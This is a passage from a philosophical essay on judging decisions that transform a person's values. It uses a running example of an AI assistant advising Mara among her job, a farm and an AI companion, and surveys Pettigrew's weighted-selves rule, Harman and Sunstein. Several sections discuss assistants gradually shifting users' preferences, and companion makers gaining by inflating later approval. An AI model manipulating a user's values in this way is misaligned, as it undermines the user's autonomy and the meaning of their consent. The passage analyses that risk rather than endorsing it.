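Mara's case has the same problem. Judging by her present values protects her from the companion, but it also rules out the farm, which might be very good for her, because she now rates both below S. The objection from lock-in is that her present values can rule out everything she might later come to value. Judging by present values also doesn't reliably keep a person's values stable, since an assistant that maximises initial ratings can still push a reluctant poet into a life that changes him.

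### Earlier values with a bad history

Manipulation may also have shaped the earlier self. The decision about the companion did not shape Mara's present values, but the assistant might have, since it may have been advising her for years. If it has gradually persuaded her that other people are tiring, her "before" ratings already reflect its influence. The same worry arises with Bob when developers first learn his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist.

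The natural reply is to use the values the person held before the manipulation, which can work if the influence has a clear starting date. But earlier influences shaped those values too, and older values fit the person's present circumstances less well. Sometimes the person has no suitable earlier values to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents deciding whether a deaf child should have a cochlear implant, which surgeons usually fit before the age of three. The choice affects which community the child will grow up in, and the child has no settled values about that. In cases like Bob's, someone has to decide which past influences discredit a person's values, and that requires an account of legitimate change as well as a date.

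### Asking how the person is willing to change

The main way to repair this approach is to ask the earlier self to judge how she would change, as well as the outcomes. Mara might say that she would be happy to end up loving farm life if she got there by spending a summer on the farm, with her friends still in touch and her job still open, but that she would not want to end up loving the companion if that happened because it had crowded out everyone else. Her 4 for the farm would then no longer settle the matter, because she has allowed her later self to overrule it on certain conditions. Her earlier self keeps its authority, and the assistant may recommend G but not D.

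*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) treats such meta-preferences as a necessary part of any ethics of preference change. It argues that the usual requirements for ideal reflection, such as full information and enough time, are themselves meta-preferences. If that is right, an assistant can't work out what Mara would endorse on reflection until it knows what she counts as good reflection.

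A preference about one's current preferences can also differ from a preference about one's future ones. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that having a guilty pleasure does not imply wanting to be rid of it. The paper calls preferences about one's future preferences "conative", and these matter most for judging an assistant's influence. It also holds that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But a chronic illness, which the paper counts as a transformative experience, can change that wish too.

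The economist George, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, proposed measuring welfare by second-order preferences. This may lead to a regress, since second-order preferences can also change and may need a third order to judge them. George answers that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that welfare can still be compared as long as the two orders don't change together. In a transformative choice, they may well change together. After D, Mara would probably love the companion and also be glad to be someone who loves it. A defender of her earlier self can insist that only the second-order preferences she held before D count, but that brings back lock-in at the level of second-order preferences.

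People's meta-preferences are also probably not detailed enough. Studies by Strohminger and Nichols and by Molouki and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people regard moral character and personality as most central to who they are. So people seem to have general views about which changes matter, but an assistant could not work out from "Don't change my moral character" whether it may encourage Mara to leave a job she is proud of. The research also found that people regard negative and unwanted changes as more drastic. If Mara's view of a change depends on whether she likes where it leads, asking her about the change may add little to asking her about the outcome. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns people's sense of identity and not the influence they would accept from an adviser.

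A cruder approach only limits how much a person's preferences change. Kanwal and Tran formalize one meta-preference, "bounded influence", as a cap on the total change over a period and another on the change at each step. If a list of numbers represents the preferences, the distance between two lists can measure the change. If nobody can observe the preferences directly, one can compare the choices they would lead to in a fixed situation. The baseline depends on the setting, and might be minimal intervention for a recommender but a human tutor for an educational system.

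In Mara's table, the changes in her three ratings add up to a distance of 2 for S, 9 for G and 14 for D, so a cap of 10 would allow the farm and exclude the companion. This is only a rough illustration, because the numbers are invented. Distance also measures only how much values change, not in which direction. Bob's turn to conspiracy theories and Diana's turn to exercise involve identical ratings, so no cap on distance could allow one and exclude the other.

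### Static and dynamic alignment

An assistant that serves someone for decades also has to decide how often to update its understanding of their values. A **statically aligned** system keeps the goals people had when its developers trained it, while a **dynamically aligned** one changes its goals as people's wants change. Both do "what people want" in some sense, since the phrase can mean what people wanted at the start or what they want now.

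The argument for dynamic alignment is that people learn, and that moral views have improved in the past, for example by extending concern to more people and animals. Fixing today's values in widely used systems would restrict those who come later. But a fixed goal is harder for a malicious person to alter, and a static system doesn't have to keep monitoring its users to learn what they want. A dynamic system must also choose between conflicting wishes, such as a resolution to exercise every day and a strong desire to go to bed late one evening. Either kind of system may gain by influencing people. A static one, for example, does better if their wants never change, which could give it an incentive to withhold information.

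Tomašev and colleagues simulated what happens when assistants pull people towards their past values while the world changes. In the model, each of 1,000 people has an assistant. One list of 60 numbers represents the person's values, and a second represents the assistant's picture of those values. A third list, the "environment", represents the values that would serve the person best in current social conditions. It drifts slightly at each of 10,000 steps, and in some experiments it also jumps. People's values move towards the environment as they learn from experience, towards their neighbours' values, and towards the assistant's picture, with some random variation. The assistant's picture is a running average of the person's values, so it always lags behind them.

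The main variable is α, the strength of the assistant's pull. Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength", but they acknowledge that the term is unusual and that one could see it as a kind of AI influence. Utility falls as people's values, or those of the assistants acting for them, move away from the environment.

After the environment jumped suddenly by 0.8 units, populations with a stronger pull (higher α) took longer to regain 90% of their previous utility. In a smaller experiment, the environment jumped by 1.5 units at step 30 of 150. People with α = 0.1 suffered a steep loss but recovered quickly, while people with α = 0.5 stayed badly adapted. They also kept using their assistants heavily, because people in the model trust an assistant that matches their values, even if both are poorly adapted to the environment. Recovery slowed most sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ, the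 rate at which the assistant updates its picture, was below 0.1.

For steady drift, a formula gives the distance by which one person falls behind:

lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

Here v is how far the environment moves at each step, and w is the rate at which people learn from it. The table shows the formula's results for w = 0.05, the study's default.

| Pull (α) | Updating rate (λ) | Lag, in steps of drift |
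|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

A stronger pull always increases the lag, but faster updating can offset much of it. Each of these assistants keeps revising its picture, so none is fully static. The same equations imply that if λ were zero, a person with α = 0.1 would move only a third of the way to a new optimum after a sudden jump, and then stay there.

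The simulation shows how lock-in could work but is not evidence that real assistants cause it. All its users have access to an assistant, and everyone in a run has the same α and λ. The result also follows largely from the assumptions. The assistant pulls people backwards, and the model defines utility as keeping up with the environment, so a stronger pull is bound to lower utility. An assistant could judge options by Mara's earlier values without drawing her back towards them.

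The most important assumption is that the environment moves in the right direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, for instance if social norms come to protect human rights less. Attachment to past values might then protect people, as the young Russian hoped it would. Their proposed remedy, "adaptive alignment", relies on the same assumption. It weakens the assistant's pull when the user's values are far from the environment, and works better if the assistant also updates its picture faster then. A real assistant would need a way to estimate which values suit the new conditions, and Mara's selves disagree partly about that.

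Frequent updating has its own risk for someone who wants protection from a foreseen change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how people can reach a transformed life through small steps, such as coffee, then dinner, then decades together, and discusses whether each step could be rational even if one leap would not be. Suppose Mara lets the companion manage her diary, then write awkward messages to friends, then keep her company when nobody else is free. The assistant consults her before every step, and she agrees by the values she holds that day, but each step changes those values slightly. After a year she may agree to D, which she rated at 1 when she started. To prevent this, the assistant would have to keep applying her original ratings for the whole year, even where she had changed her mind for good reasons.

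## Judging by the values held afterwards

The main reason for judging a decision by the values a person holds afterwards is that the later self knows from experience what the earlier self could only guess at. If Mara joins the farming community (G), the later Mara who gives it a 9 will have spent several winters there. The later Mara also has to live with the result, whether she is in her old job (S), on the farm, or with the AI companion (D).

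People also often thank those who pushed them into something. A child may dread piano lessons and later be grateful to the parents who insisted on them. Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) examines this way of justifying a decision made for someone else. She quotes Gerald Dworkin, who compared parental paternalism to a wager that children will eventually see the wisdom of the restrictions, and who used the term "future-oriented consent" for what they will come to welcome. Howard finds much in favour of this justification. Parents who rely on it have to think about what their particular child will come to value, but they need not prove that, say, home schooling is objectively better than public school. They can also use it when the child faces an experience the parents have never had, because people who have had it can tell them how they now feel about it.

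Mara, however, already has values and can refuse, whereas parents have to choose for a child whose values are still forming. Her later thanks could also be ambiguous, because endorsing a decision differs from accepting its results. In Howard's example, a parent gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy about the money and still think the decision was unjustified. Mara could likewise be happy on the farm and still think her assistant should never have steered her there, an objection that a satisfaction score would not record.

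### Better off "as judged by themselves"

The best-known version of this approach is Thaler and Sunstein's test that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains that the goal is people's welfare, and that their own judgments are a good but imperfect way to tell whether a nudge has increased it. He also asks whether to use the judgments people make before the nudge or after it.

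In many cases the timing makes no difference, because the person welcomes the nudge both before and after it. A man with heart disease wants to take his medication but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. A professor keeps meaning to join the university's pension plan, and one year the university enrols her automatically. Sunstein compares such nudges to a GPS device, which has better information about the route than the driver but lets the driver choose the destination. He adds cases of weak self-control, such as a smoker who wishes he could quit and finally does because of the pictures on the packet. The economist Robert Sugden had doubted that many people would admit to such a problem. In what Sunstein calls a preliminary test, he asked about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had a self-control issue while 22% disagreed.

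When a nudge itself produces a preference, it matters whether people judge the nudge before or after it takes effect. Sunstein imagines an employee whom a default rule places in a cheap health plan with limited coverage. She prefers that plan and has no interest in switching. If the default had placed her in an expensive plan with better coverage, she would have preferred that one. Whichever default the employer chooses, she will agree that it made her better off. Sunstein accepts that asking her afterwards then gives no unique answer, but he thinks this test is still useful because it excludes any nudge that people would dislike afterwards. For example, it excludes a cafeteria's decision to put salads at the front if a customer who used to eat burgers doesn't like them. He concedes that this may not be entirely comforting if planners succeed in changing what people want, and recalls the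 last lines of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend the point to transformative choices. In their view, the chooser's judgment has authority because deferring to it respects the chooser and may promote welfare, since people are uniquely placed to know whether a choice has made them better off. But after a life-changing experience people might be happy with their choice either way, so the test is indeterminate. Paul and Sunstein think a direct appeal to welfare may settle the matter. All three of Mara's options pass the test in this sense. Unlike the employee, who had no preference before the default, Mara already has one. The indeterminacy comes from asking her afterwards, because only S would pass if the test used her present judgment.

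In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2022) read Paul and Sunstein (2019) as saying that a nudge is acceptable so long as people assent to it later. They object that such consent authorises a stronger form of paternalism. In the original theory of nudging, a planner corrects a bias that keeps people from getting what they already want. If later assent is enough, the planner no longer has to show that there was a bias, or that people wanted anything in particular.

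Fabian and Dold illustrate this with a proposal to use smaller plates in cafeterias. Its proponents argued that large plates create a visual illusion that leads people to take too much food, and that customers were just as satisfied with small ones. But other researchers suggest that diners take a plate's size as a sign of how much is appropriate to eat. If so, small plates may introduce a bias where there was none, and customers would still report being satisfied. Fabian and Dold warn that if people have no preferences of their own, those of policymakers will often take their place.

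Sunstein's reply to Sugden partly answers this criticism in advance. He says that he and Thaler openly embrace a mild paternalism, and that the test is meant to limit it. The more a planner can change what people like, the less the test limits the planner. A cafeteria manager can change tastes only a little, so customers who hate salad will mostly go on hating it, and pushing them towards it will fail the test. The test rules out very little for an assistant that can lead Mara to give 10 to a life she now rates at 1.

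### "I'll be glad I did it"

People also apply this test to their own choices. Someone choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema may reason that they should work because tomorrow they will be glad they did. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, thinks this is good reasoning, but points out that the same form of argument supports some choices that look clearly bad. A fourteen-year-old girl considering having a baby can correctly predict that she would love the child and be glad she had it, but it hardly follows that she should have a baby at that age.

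By "glad" Harman means a preference, not a feeling. A person is glad of a choice if, all things considered, they prefer what happened to what would have happened otherwise. She spells out the argument in four steps:

1. In the future I will be glad I made this choice, and my preference will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.
2. If I reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and expect to be no worse at knowing the facts or judging what is valuable by then, I should have that preference now.
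3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

The first step already excludes some self-ratifying options. Harman imagines a drug that warps people's perceptions, so that they make terrible choices and are very happy with them. They would be glad they took it, but their gladness would be unreasonable. She also imagines an explorer who will find misleading evidence of a great discovery and conclude that the expedition was worthwhile. The girl's later gladness has neither defect, because she will love a real child and understand her situation accurately.

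The second step, which Harman calls "Reflection for Desires", seems plausible because a similar principle seems to hold for beliefs. If someone knows that they will have better evidence next week and will then reasonably think rain is likely, they should think so now, much as they would defer to an expert. Harman argues that preferences work differently. The standard for beliefs is always truth, which does not change from one week to the next, but what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom a person loves, and that does change.

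A justified attachment afterwards need not justify the choice that led to it. A woman who had a child at fourteen may grant at thirty that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She can still reasonably prefer that her child exists, because she loves that child. When she was deciding at fourteen, she had no such child to love, so she did not yet have this reason. She could only predict that she would have it later, and she had good reasons to wait.

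Harman's other main example is more controversial. Parents of a deaf baby decide against a cochlear implant because they expect to love the deaf adult their child becomes and to be glad of their choice. Harman believes they should choose the implant because deafness limits a person's possibilities more than it adds to them. Howard disagrees and says that many people in the Deaf community would reject the comparison. The example can still work despite this disagreement, because Harman's case against the second step requires only that it not be true that the parents *should* prefer to leave the baby deaf. Whichever choice is better, the fact that they expect to love the deaf adult doesn't establish that they should.

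The girl will also be glad if she waits, because she will love the child she has in her twenties, so the argument supports both choices. Harman agrees that this shows the argument is faulty but denies that it explains the fault. When people expect to be glad either way, they tend to conclude that both choices are reasonable. For the girl, that weaker conclusion is also false, since having a baby at fourteen would be unreasonable. An assistant would make the same mistake if it told Mara that all three of her options were fine because she would be content with any of them.

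On Harman's account, later gladness is evidence that a choice is right and does not make it right. Working on the paper really is the better choice, and this explains both why the writer should do it and why they will be glad. The evidence loses its force in certain conditions, which Harman calls defeaters. Her partial list has four:

- the gladness would be unreasonable;
- it would come from misleading evidence;
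- it would come from love for someone;
- it would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

The fourth condition covers many transformative choices unrelated to children. Harman's example is joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. A recruit who now likes challenging authority expects to become tough and respectful, and to value the change. Harman argues that this prediction is not a good reason to enlist. Mara's move to the farm looks similar. After G she may be glad mainly because she can no longer imagine herself as the lawyer she would have remained, and if so, her 9 is not evidence that she should go. It is not evidence against going either, since the farm may be better for reasons unrelated to her later approval.

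Howard objects that this account offers no guidance in the cases where people most want it. If gladness that results from a transformation doesn't count, nobody can learn anything from it about whether to undergo one. This may be too strong a reading of Harman, whose conditions concern where the gladness comes from. Mara might be glad partly because she learnt that farm work is absorbing, and partly because she has become attached to her neighbours. Nothing on Harman's list is a reason to discount the first part. It would still be hard for Mara, or anyone advising her, to predict how much of her gladness would be of each kind.

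### Advice that depends on what the person expects to do

The first step of Harman's argument has a further difficulty. As she notes, it applies only to someone who has already decided. Until Mara has chosen the farm, she can predict only that she would be glad if she went, not that she will be glad she went.

*Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden 2015) examines a general version of this feature. It concerns what a person "subjectively ought" to do, meaning what they ought to do given their beliefs rather than the facts. A hungry party guest who has no idea that the delicious hors d'oeuvres contain botulism subjectively ought to eat them. Some theories of the subjective ought imply that what a person ought to do at a certain time sometimes depends on what they believe they will do then. Hare and Hedden call this Decision Dependence.

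A rule that required people to follow the values they expect to have would be decision-dependent in this way. If Mara expects to stay in her job, she expects to have the values in the second row of her table, which favour S. If she expects to take the companion, she expects values that favour D. Each decision reinforces itself, because her belief that she will choose an option makes the rule recommend it. An assistant could exploit this just by making a confident prediction. If it tells her that people like her nearly always end up with a companion, and she believes it, the rule recommends D.

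The rule can also recommend against whichever option a person is about to choose. Someone who would miss whichever they gave up, the city or the country, expects their later values to favour the one they didn't choose. When they lean towards the country, the rule recommends the city, and when they switch, it recommends the country, so they could follow it only by failing to foresee what they will do.

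The obvious repair is to say that a fact can't justify an action if the fact depends on the person's taking that action. Harman discusses such a principle, which Caspar Hare had pressed on her, and doubts that it captures what is wrong. Suppose someone ought to do something, but will reasonably regret it if they do it and reasonably be glad if they don't. Either way, they will prefer having avoided it. That preference doesn't depend on their choice, but acting on it would still be a mistake. Harman leaves open whether there are any such cases.

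The ban also excludes too much. A child's later love of music depends on the piano lessons but seems to count in their favour. Howard makes this point against John Rawls, who imagined a psychiatrist considering a treatment, such as shock therapy, that would replace a patient's philosophical belief with a different one. Rawls thought the patient's later approval would be irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard agrees that it is somewhat circular to call the treatment permissible because the patient will approve, when she will approve only because she had it. But all values have causes, including upbringing and relationships. If the patient develops new views over time and can defend them with reasons that don't mention the treatment, Howard thinks her approval can carry some weight. Whether it does depends on how the treatment worked, which her approval doesn't reveal.

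### Which later judge?

"The later self" can refer to several different judges, and they give Mara different advice.

The simplest judge is the Mara whom the chosen option produces. Since all three options are self-ratifying, this judge approves whichever one the assistant picks. A designer who wants a single recommendation might compare how each resulting Mara rates her own life, which favours the companion (10, against 9 for the farm and 7 for the job). Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF to the final-reward rule, which also uses the values the person holds at the end.

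This comparison needs a common scale for the three Maras. Even if one exists, Harman gives a reason to distrust the comparison. She describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she doesn't have the child, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent. If she does, she will love the child so much that she can't bear the thought of the child not existing, even though she will recognise that it would have been wiser not to have it. If she chose the option she would later be most glad of, she would have the fifth child. The strength of later approval may therefore reflect how attached an option makes someone rather than how good it is. A company that wanted its companion to win the comparison would have a reason to make life without it as hard to imagine as possible.

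Another possibility is to consult every later Mara that the options could produce. Howard defends a similar view of decisions made on behalf of others. She thinks later attitudes can help justify such a decision, but only if the decision-maker considers the attitudes in all the relevant possible futures. Her starkest case is A. J. Liebling's story of an old French circus clown whose father broke his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The old man blessed his father for it. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but relying on it would have ignored the son with unbroken legs, who would presumably have been horrified at the alternative. Considering both sons doesn't by itself settle whether the decision was justified, since each may prefer his own life, but it shows that the clown's gratitude is only one of the relevant attitudes.

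For Mara, the result depends on how the assistant combines the opinions. The Mara after S ranks the options S, G, D. After G she ranks them G, S, D, and after D she ranks them D, S, G. In pairwise votes, S beats each of the others two to one. If the assistant adds up the ratings instead, which again requires a common scale, G wins with 14 points against 12 each for S and D. The companion does not win by either method, but the vote also depends on which options are on the list. If the assistant offered three brands of companion instead of one, and each would produce a Mara who prefers any companion to the other two lives, three of the five later Maras would vote for a companion over S.

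Harman considers a stricter principle that uses several futures: a person should do something if they would be glad to have done it and would regret not having done it. This principle does not apply when people will be glad either way, so it would not support the companion or any other option for Mara. Harman is not sure the principle is true, because reasonable aversions may lead people to regret the right choice, just as some reasonable attachments make them glad of the wrong one.

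The remaining candidate is a judge who has lived both lives. John Stuart Mill used such judges in *Utilitarianism* (1861) to compare the quality of pleasures. He held that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer. Such a judge seems to have the later self's knowledge and to know the other life as well.

Mara's table seems to contain judges like this for comparing S with G and S with D. After G, she has been both a lawyer and a farmer, and she rates the farm at 9 and the job at 2. If she stays in her job, she never learns what the farm is like, so her preference for S carries less authority. On this test, G beats S. After D, she has both worked as a lawyer and lived with a companion, and she prefers the companion by 10 to 3, so D also beats S. None of the later Maras has lived both on the farm and with the companion,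 so none of them is qualified to compare G with D.

Mill added a condition that might disqualify the Mara after D. His judges must be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, and he believed that people who sink from higher pleasures to lower ones have usually lost the capacity for the higher ones first. After a few years with the companion, Mara may rate other lives poorly because she has lost the habit of enjoying other people's company. But ten years of farming might also have dulled her enjoyment of legal argument. If the assistant applies Mill's condition strictly, it may have to disqualify both later Maras, since a transformative experience often changes what a person can enjoy. If it applies the condition only to D, it needs a further reason to think that the capacities Mara loses with the companion matter more than those she loses on the farm. Mill had such a reason, because he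 ranked pleasures partly by the faculties they use, but the verdict then depends on more than the judge's experience.

An assistant could look for people who made such a change and later reversed it, such as lawyers who farmed for some years and went back to the law, or people who relied on a companion and then gave it up. They know both lives, and some of them may still be able to enjoy both. But they are a biased sample, because the people whom the new life suited best or changed most are less likely to have left it.

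## Weighing the earlier and later selves together

An assistant could count both the Mara who asks for advice and the Mara who lives with the result, as Pettigrew proposes. In his Open for Debate post, he describes the present self as deciding on behalf of a collective of past and future selves until the next one takes over. Because the decision affects future selves, the present self owes their values some consideration, much as a voter may weigh the interests of other citizens.

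### The rule

Pettigrew turns this idea into a decision rule in his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which he drafted in 2018. The person should choose the option a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ_s P_a(s) × [α_{s,1} U_{s,1}(a, s) + … + α_{s,n} U_{s,n}(a, s)]

where

- s is a state, meaning one way things might turn out, including what the person values at each time from 1 to n;
- P_a(s) is the probability the present self gives to s if they choose a;
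- U_{s,i}(a, s) is the utility that the self at time i gives to that outcome;
- α_{s,i} is the weight on that self. The weights in each state are zero or more and add up to 1, and they may differ from one state to another.

The rule uses only the present self's probabilities, because the beliefs of all the selves are meant to match the truth. If Mara has already taken account of everything she knows about her other selves' beliefs, they can't complain that she relies on her own best estimate. They could complain if she relied only on her own values, since their values have no such common standard.

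Pettigrew averages utilities instead of preferences because a ranking leaves out how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. He compares two groups of three, in which the first and third members prefer a to b and the second prefers b to a. In one group, the members rate a at 10, 4 and 7 and b at 1, 5 and 3, so the averages are 7 for a and 3 for b. In the other, they rate a at 5, 1 and 6 and b at 4, 10 and 4, so the averages are 4 and 6. A method that used only rankings would have to treat the groups alike, but the averages favour a in the first group and b in the second.

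He argues for a weighted average on the grounds that a compromise should not be further from any self's ratings than it has to be. He measures the gap between two sets of ratings as a straight-line distance, which he derives from five conditions on any such measure. For any compromise that isn't a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self. This supports averaging but doesn't help to choose the weights, because every set of weights passes the test.

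The result can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If the outcome is just "becoming Sophie's parent", all his selves rate it at 2 and rate not adopting at 1, so he should adopt. He then splits the outcome by whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, and supposes that his values will shift as he gathers evidence about which she is. With equal weights, adopting now scores 0, so he should not adopt. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves would ever care about, which would be hard for a person or an assistant to do before a transformative choice.

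### Mara's scores

In the simplest version of Mara's case, she is certain how each option would change her. Let w be the weight on her present self and 1 − w the weight on the self that the option would produce. Staying in the job (S) scores 6w + 7(1 − w), or 7 − w. The farming community (G) scores 9 − 5w, and the AI companion (D) scores 10 − 9w.

| Weight on the earlier self (w) | S | G | D | Best option |
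|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | 10 | D |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 9.1 | D |
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 7 | 6.4 | G |
| 0.7 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 | S |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | S |

Life S is best when the weight w is above 0.5, life G when it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and life D when it is below 0.25. Giving the two selves equal weight (w = 0.5) leaves S and G tied.

It is unclear what treating the selves equally would mean. If each year of Mara's life counts as one self, and she has forty years ahead of her, her present self gets a weight of 1/41 and D wins. If fifteen past years in which she held her present values also count, the weight on those values rises to 16/56, or about 0.29, and G wins.

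Mara's probabilities matter too. At w = 0.4, the farm is best if it is certain to change her. If it has a one in five chance of leaving her values as they are, its score falls from 7 to 6.4, and the job is best, with 6.6.

A fixed weight gives limited protection against a product that makes people rate it highly. If Mara's present self has a weight of 0.9, S scores 6.1 and D scores 1.9. But each extra point in her later rating of the companion adds 0.1 to D's score, so a later rating of 53 would make D the best option. (The ratings in Mara's table stop at 10, but one self may value something far more than another does.) Under any fixed weight below 1, a high enough later rating would do the same. Counting the earlier self means the companion's maker has to produce a higher later rating, but the maker still gains from increasing that rating.

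### Setting the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on the weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves with a stronger connection to the present one, an idea he takes from Parfit. Selves can be connected by shared memories, beliefs and experiences, which usually fade with time, and also by sacrifice. Pettigrew imagines Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let that hope tip the balance. Similarly, if the young Mara gave up her twenties to qualify as a lawyer, the present Mara may give some weight to what her younger self wanted.

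This departs from a common view, which Pettigrew attributes to the philosopher Richard Brandt, that past desires should count for nothing. But Pettigrew rejects one popular argument against Brandt, about a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed. He suspects that fear is tempting the man to act against values he still holds. If so, the man's present values alone give him reason to refuse the priest. An assistant would likewise have to distinguish a change in values from a temptation to act against them before it treated a sudden change in someone's requests as the arrival of a new self.

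Closeness of values is the connection that matters most for Mara. Pettigrew introduces it to deal with what he calls the Stoic objection, that equal weights reward people for adapting to their circumstances. Suppose someone can either fight oppression or learn to accept it. Their past, present and future selves would all rate the reformed society at 4. Their past and present selves rate the oppressive one at 2, but they could train themselves so that their future self rates it at 9. With equal weights, adapting scores (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3, which is higher than the 4 for reform.

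He therefore proposes giving a self less weight the further its values are from the person's present ones, counting only the values relevant to the decision. His main example is Aneri, who is choosing between conservation work and the police. She knows of research suggesting that police training itself leads recruits to value conformity more. In one version, all her selves would rate conservation at 6, while she rates police work at 2 now and would rate it at 18 after training. She should join the police only if her future self's weight is above a quarter, and the distance between 2 and 18 is a reason to make that weight lower.

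For Mara, this could rule out the companion without ruling out the farm. Suppose her later self gets a weight of 0.9 after S, 0.7 after G and 0.4 after D. The scores are then 6.9, 7.5 and 4.6, so G scores highest. If the weights fall faster, to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, S scores highest, with 6.9 against 6.5 for G and 2.8 for D. The verdict now depends on how quickly the weight falls with distance, which Pettigrew leaves open.

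Pettigrew says that as a future self's ratings become more extreme, its falling weight balances them out, but this is true only if the weight falls fast enough. Let d be the straight-line distance between Mara's ratings before and after an option. If the later self's weight is 1/(1 + d), D's score stays below 2 however much she comes to love the companion. If the weight is 1/√(1 + d), a later rating of 40 is enough to make D the best option.

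Small steps weaken the protection further, as they do when an assistant keeps updating to Mara's current values. Each new self is close to the previous one and so gets a high weight. The penalty for distance therefore protects Mara only if the assistant scores the whole path from where she started.

In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that weighting selves by their closeness can favour the wrong one. Pettigrew's Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that once he retires he would rather keep the money. Giving more weight to his present values supports the commitment. Burri imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend that tenth on quirky portraits but knows she will later prefer charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her retired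 self more weight because its values are morally better.

The theory can allow this, since it lets people add further reasons for weighting one self more than another. But Burri finds its practical guidance limited because of that freedom. The rational part of the theory requires little more of the weights than that they sum to one, so deciding about Fernanda is almost entirely a matter of choosing them. If an assistant used the rule, someone would have to choose its weights too, and a developer who also sold companions would have an interest in a low w.

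### Why later gladness drops out

Pettigrew's rule compares the ratings Mara would give each option after choosing it, which are 10 for the companion, 9 for the farm and 7 for the job, and then adds her present ratings. It leaves out the 3 for the job and 2 for the farm that she would give after choosing D. Those two ratings, together with the 10, are what make D self-ratifying, so without them the rule doesn't test whether she will be glad of her choice.

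Pettigrew concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" is always bad reasoning, even for someone deciding whether to go for a run or watch a film. This is a stronger claim than Harman's, which is that later gladness fails as evidence only under certain conditions. Pettigrew is right that gladness doesn't settle the choice, since the runner may strongly prefer the film now, or might have enjoyed it even more. But people who predict that they will be glad they ran may only be making a rough estimate of how good the run will be, and his rule needs such estimates.

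The rule also gives an answer when every choice leads to regret. Pettigrew takes an example from the philosopher Krister Bykvist, whose 2006 paper *Prudence for Changing Selves* he describes as the closest to his own project. Someone deciding whether to marry knows that they will wish they had stayed single if they marry and wish they had married if they don't, so neither option is self-ratifying. Suppose they would rate marriage at 6 and single life at 8 after marrying, but marriage at 5 and single life at 3 after staying single. If they have no preference now, Pettigrew's rule favors marrying, because 6 is more than 3.

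Pettigrew defends such results with an example about taste. On one menu, the diner takes a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then eats the sorbet. On the other, the diner takes a pill that makes them hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less, and then eats the ice cream. The diner will prefer ice cream either way, but the sorbet menu is obviously better.

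The same reasoning looks worse in Carroll and colleagues' case. The person rates inaction 5 and an action 0, but would rate them 25 and 20 once the assistant has taken the action. Under Pettigrew's rule, inaction scores 5 and the action scores 20(1 − w), so the action scores higher whenever w is below 0.75. Yet the person prefers inaction now and would still prefer it after either choice. The unanimity rule would forbid the action.

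A higher number for the sorbet means more enjoyment, which is a reason to choose it, but in the other example a higher number may mean only that the changed person rates everything higher. Telling these cases apart requires a way to compare the utilities of different selves.

### Putting the selves on one scale

Pettigrew's rule requires the selves' utility scales to share both a zero and a unit, the two things that define a scale such as Celsius. Most methods of group choice require less. When a fixed group chooses by averaging its members' utilities, their scales need only the same unit, because adding 3 to all of one member's ratings raises every option's score equally. In a transformative choice, each option brings a different self into the group. Adding 3 to every rating by the self Mara would become after D would leave that self's preferences unchanged but raise only D's score.

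The unit of the rating scale can by itself decide Mara's case. If a correct common scale halved the ratings Mara would give after D, D would score 5 − 4w, which is below the farm's 9 − 5w at every weight.

Pettigrew considers several standard solutions and rejects them:

- **Imagining being each self.** The economist John Harsanyi proposed ranking outcomes such as "being Ben in this situation" and "being Camille in that one". This requires accurate empathy with a future self, which may be missing in exactly these cases.
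- **Setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1.** A person could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by imagining a new and more terrible worst outcome.
- **Finding outcomes whose value stays the same.** Aneri might say that she likes chocolate ice cream as much as ever. But if utility covers everything she cares about, eating it as a contented police officer is worth more to her than it would have been before, because her life as a whole is.

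His own proposal, the "matching intervals" solution, relies on comparing differences. A person may be able to judge that their rating of an outcome has changed by as much as the gap they used to see between two outcomes. Suppose that Mara, after some years on the farm, judges that her rating of farm life has risen by the gap she used to see between the job and the companion. That gap was 5, so her rating of farm life has gone from 4 to 9. Suppose she also judges that her rating of the job has fallen by the gap she used to see between the job and unemployment, which she rated at 2. That gap was 4, so her rating of the job has gone from 6 to 2. Together, the two judgments fix the zero and the unit of her new scale.

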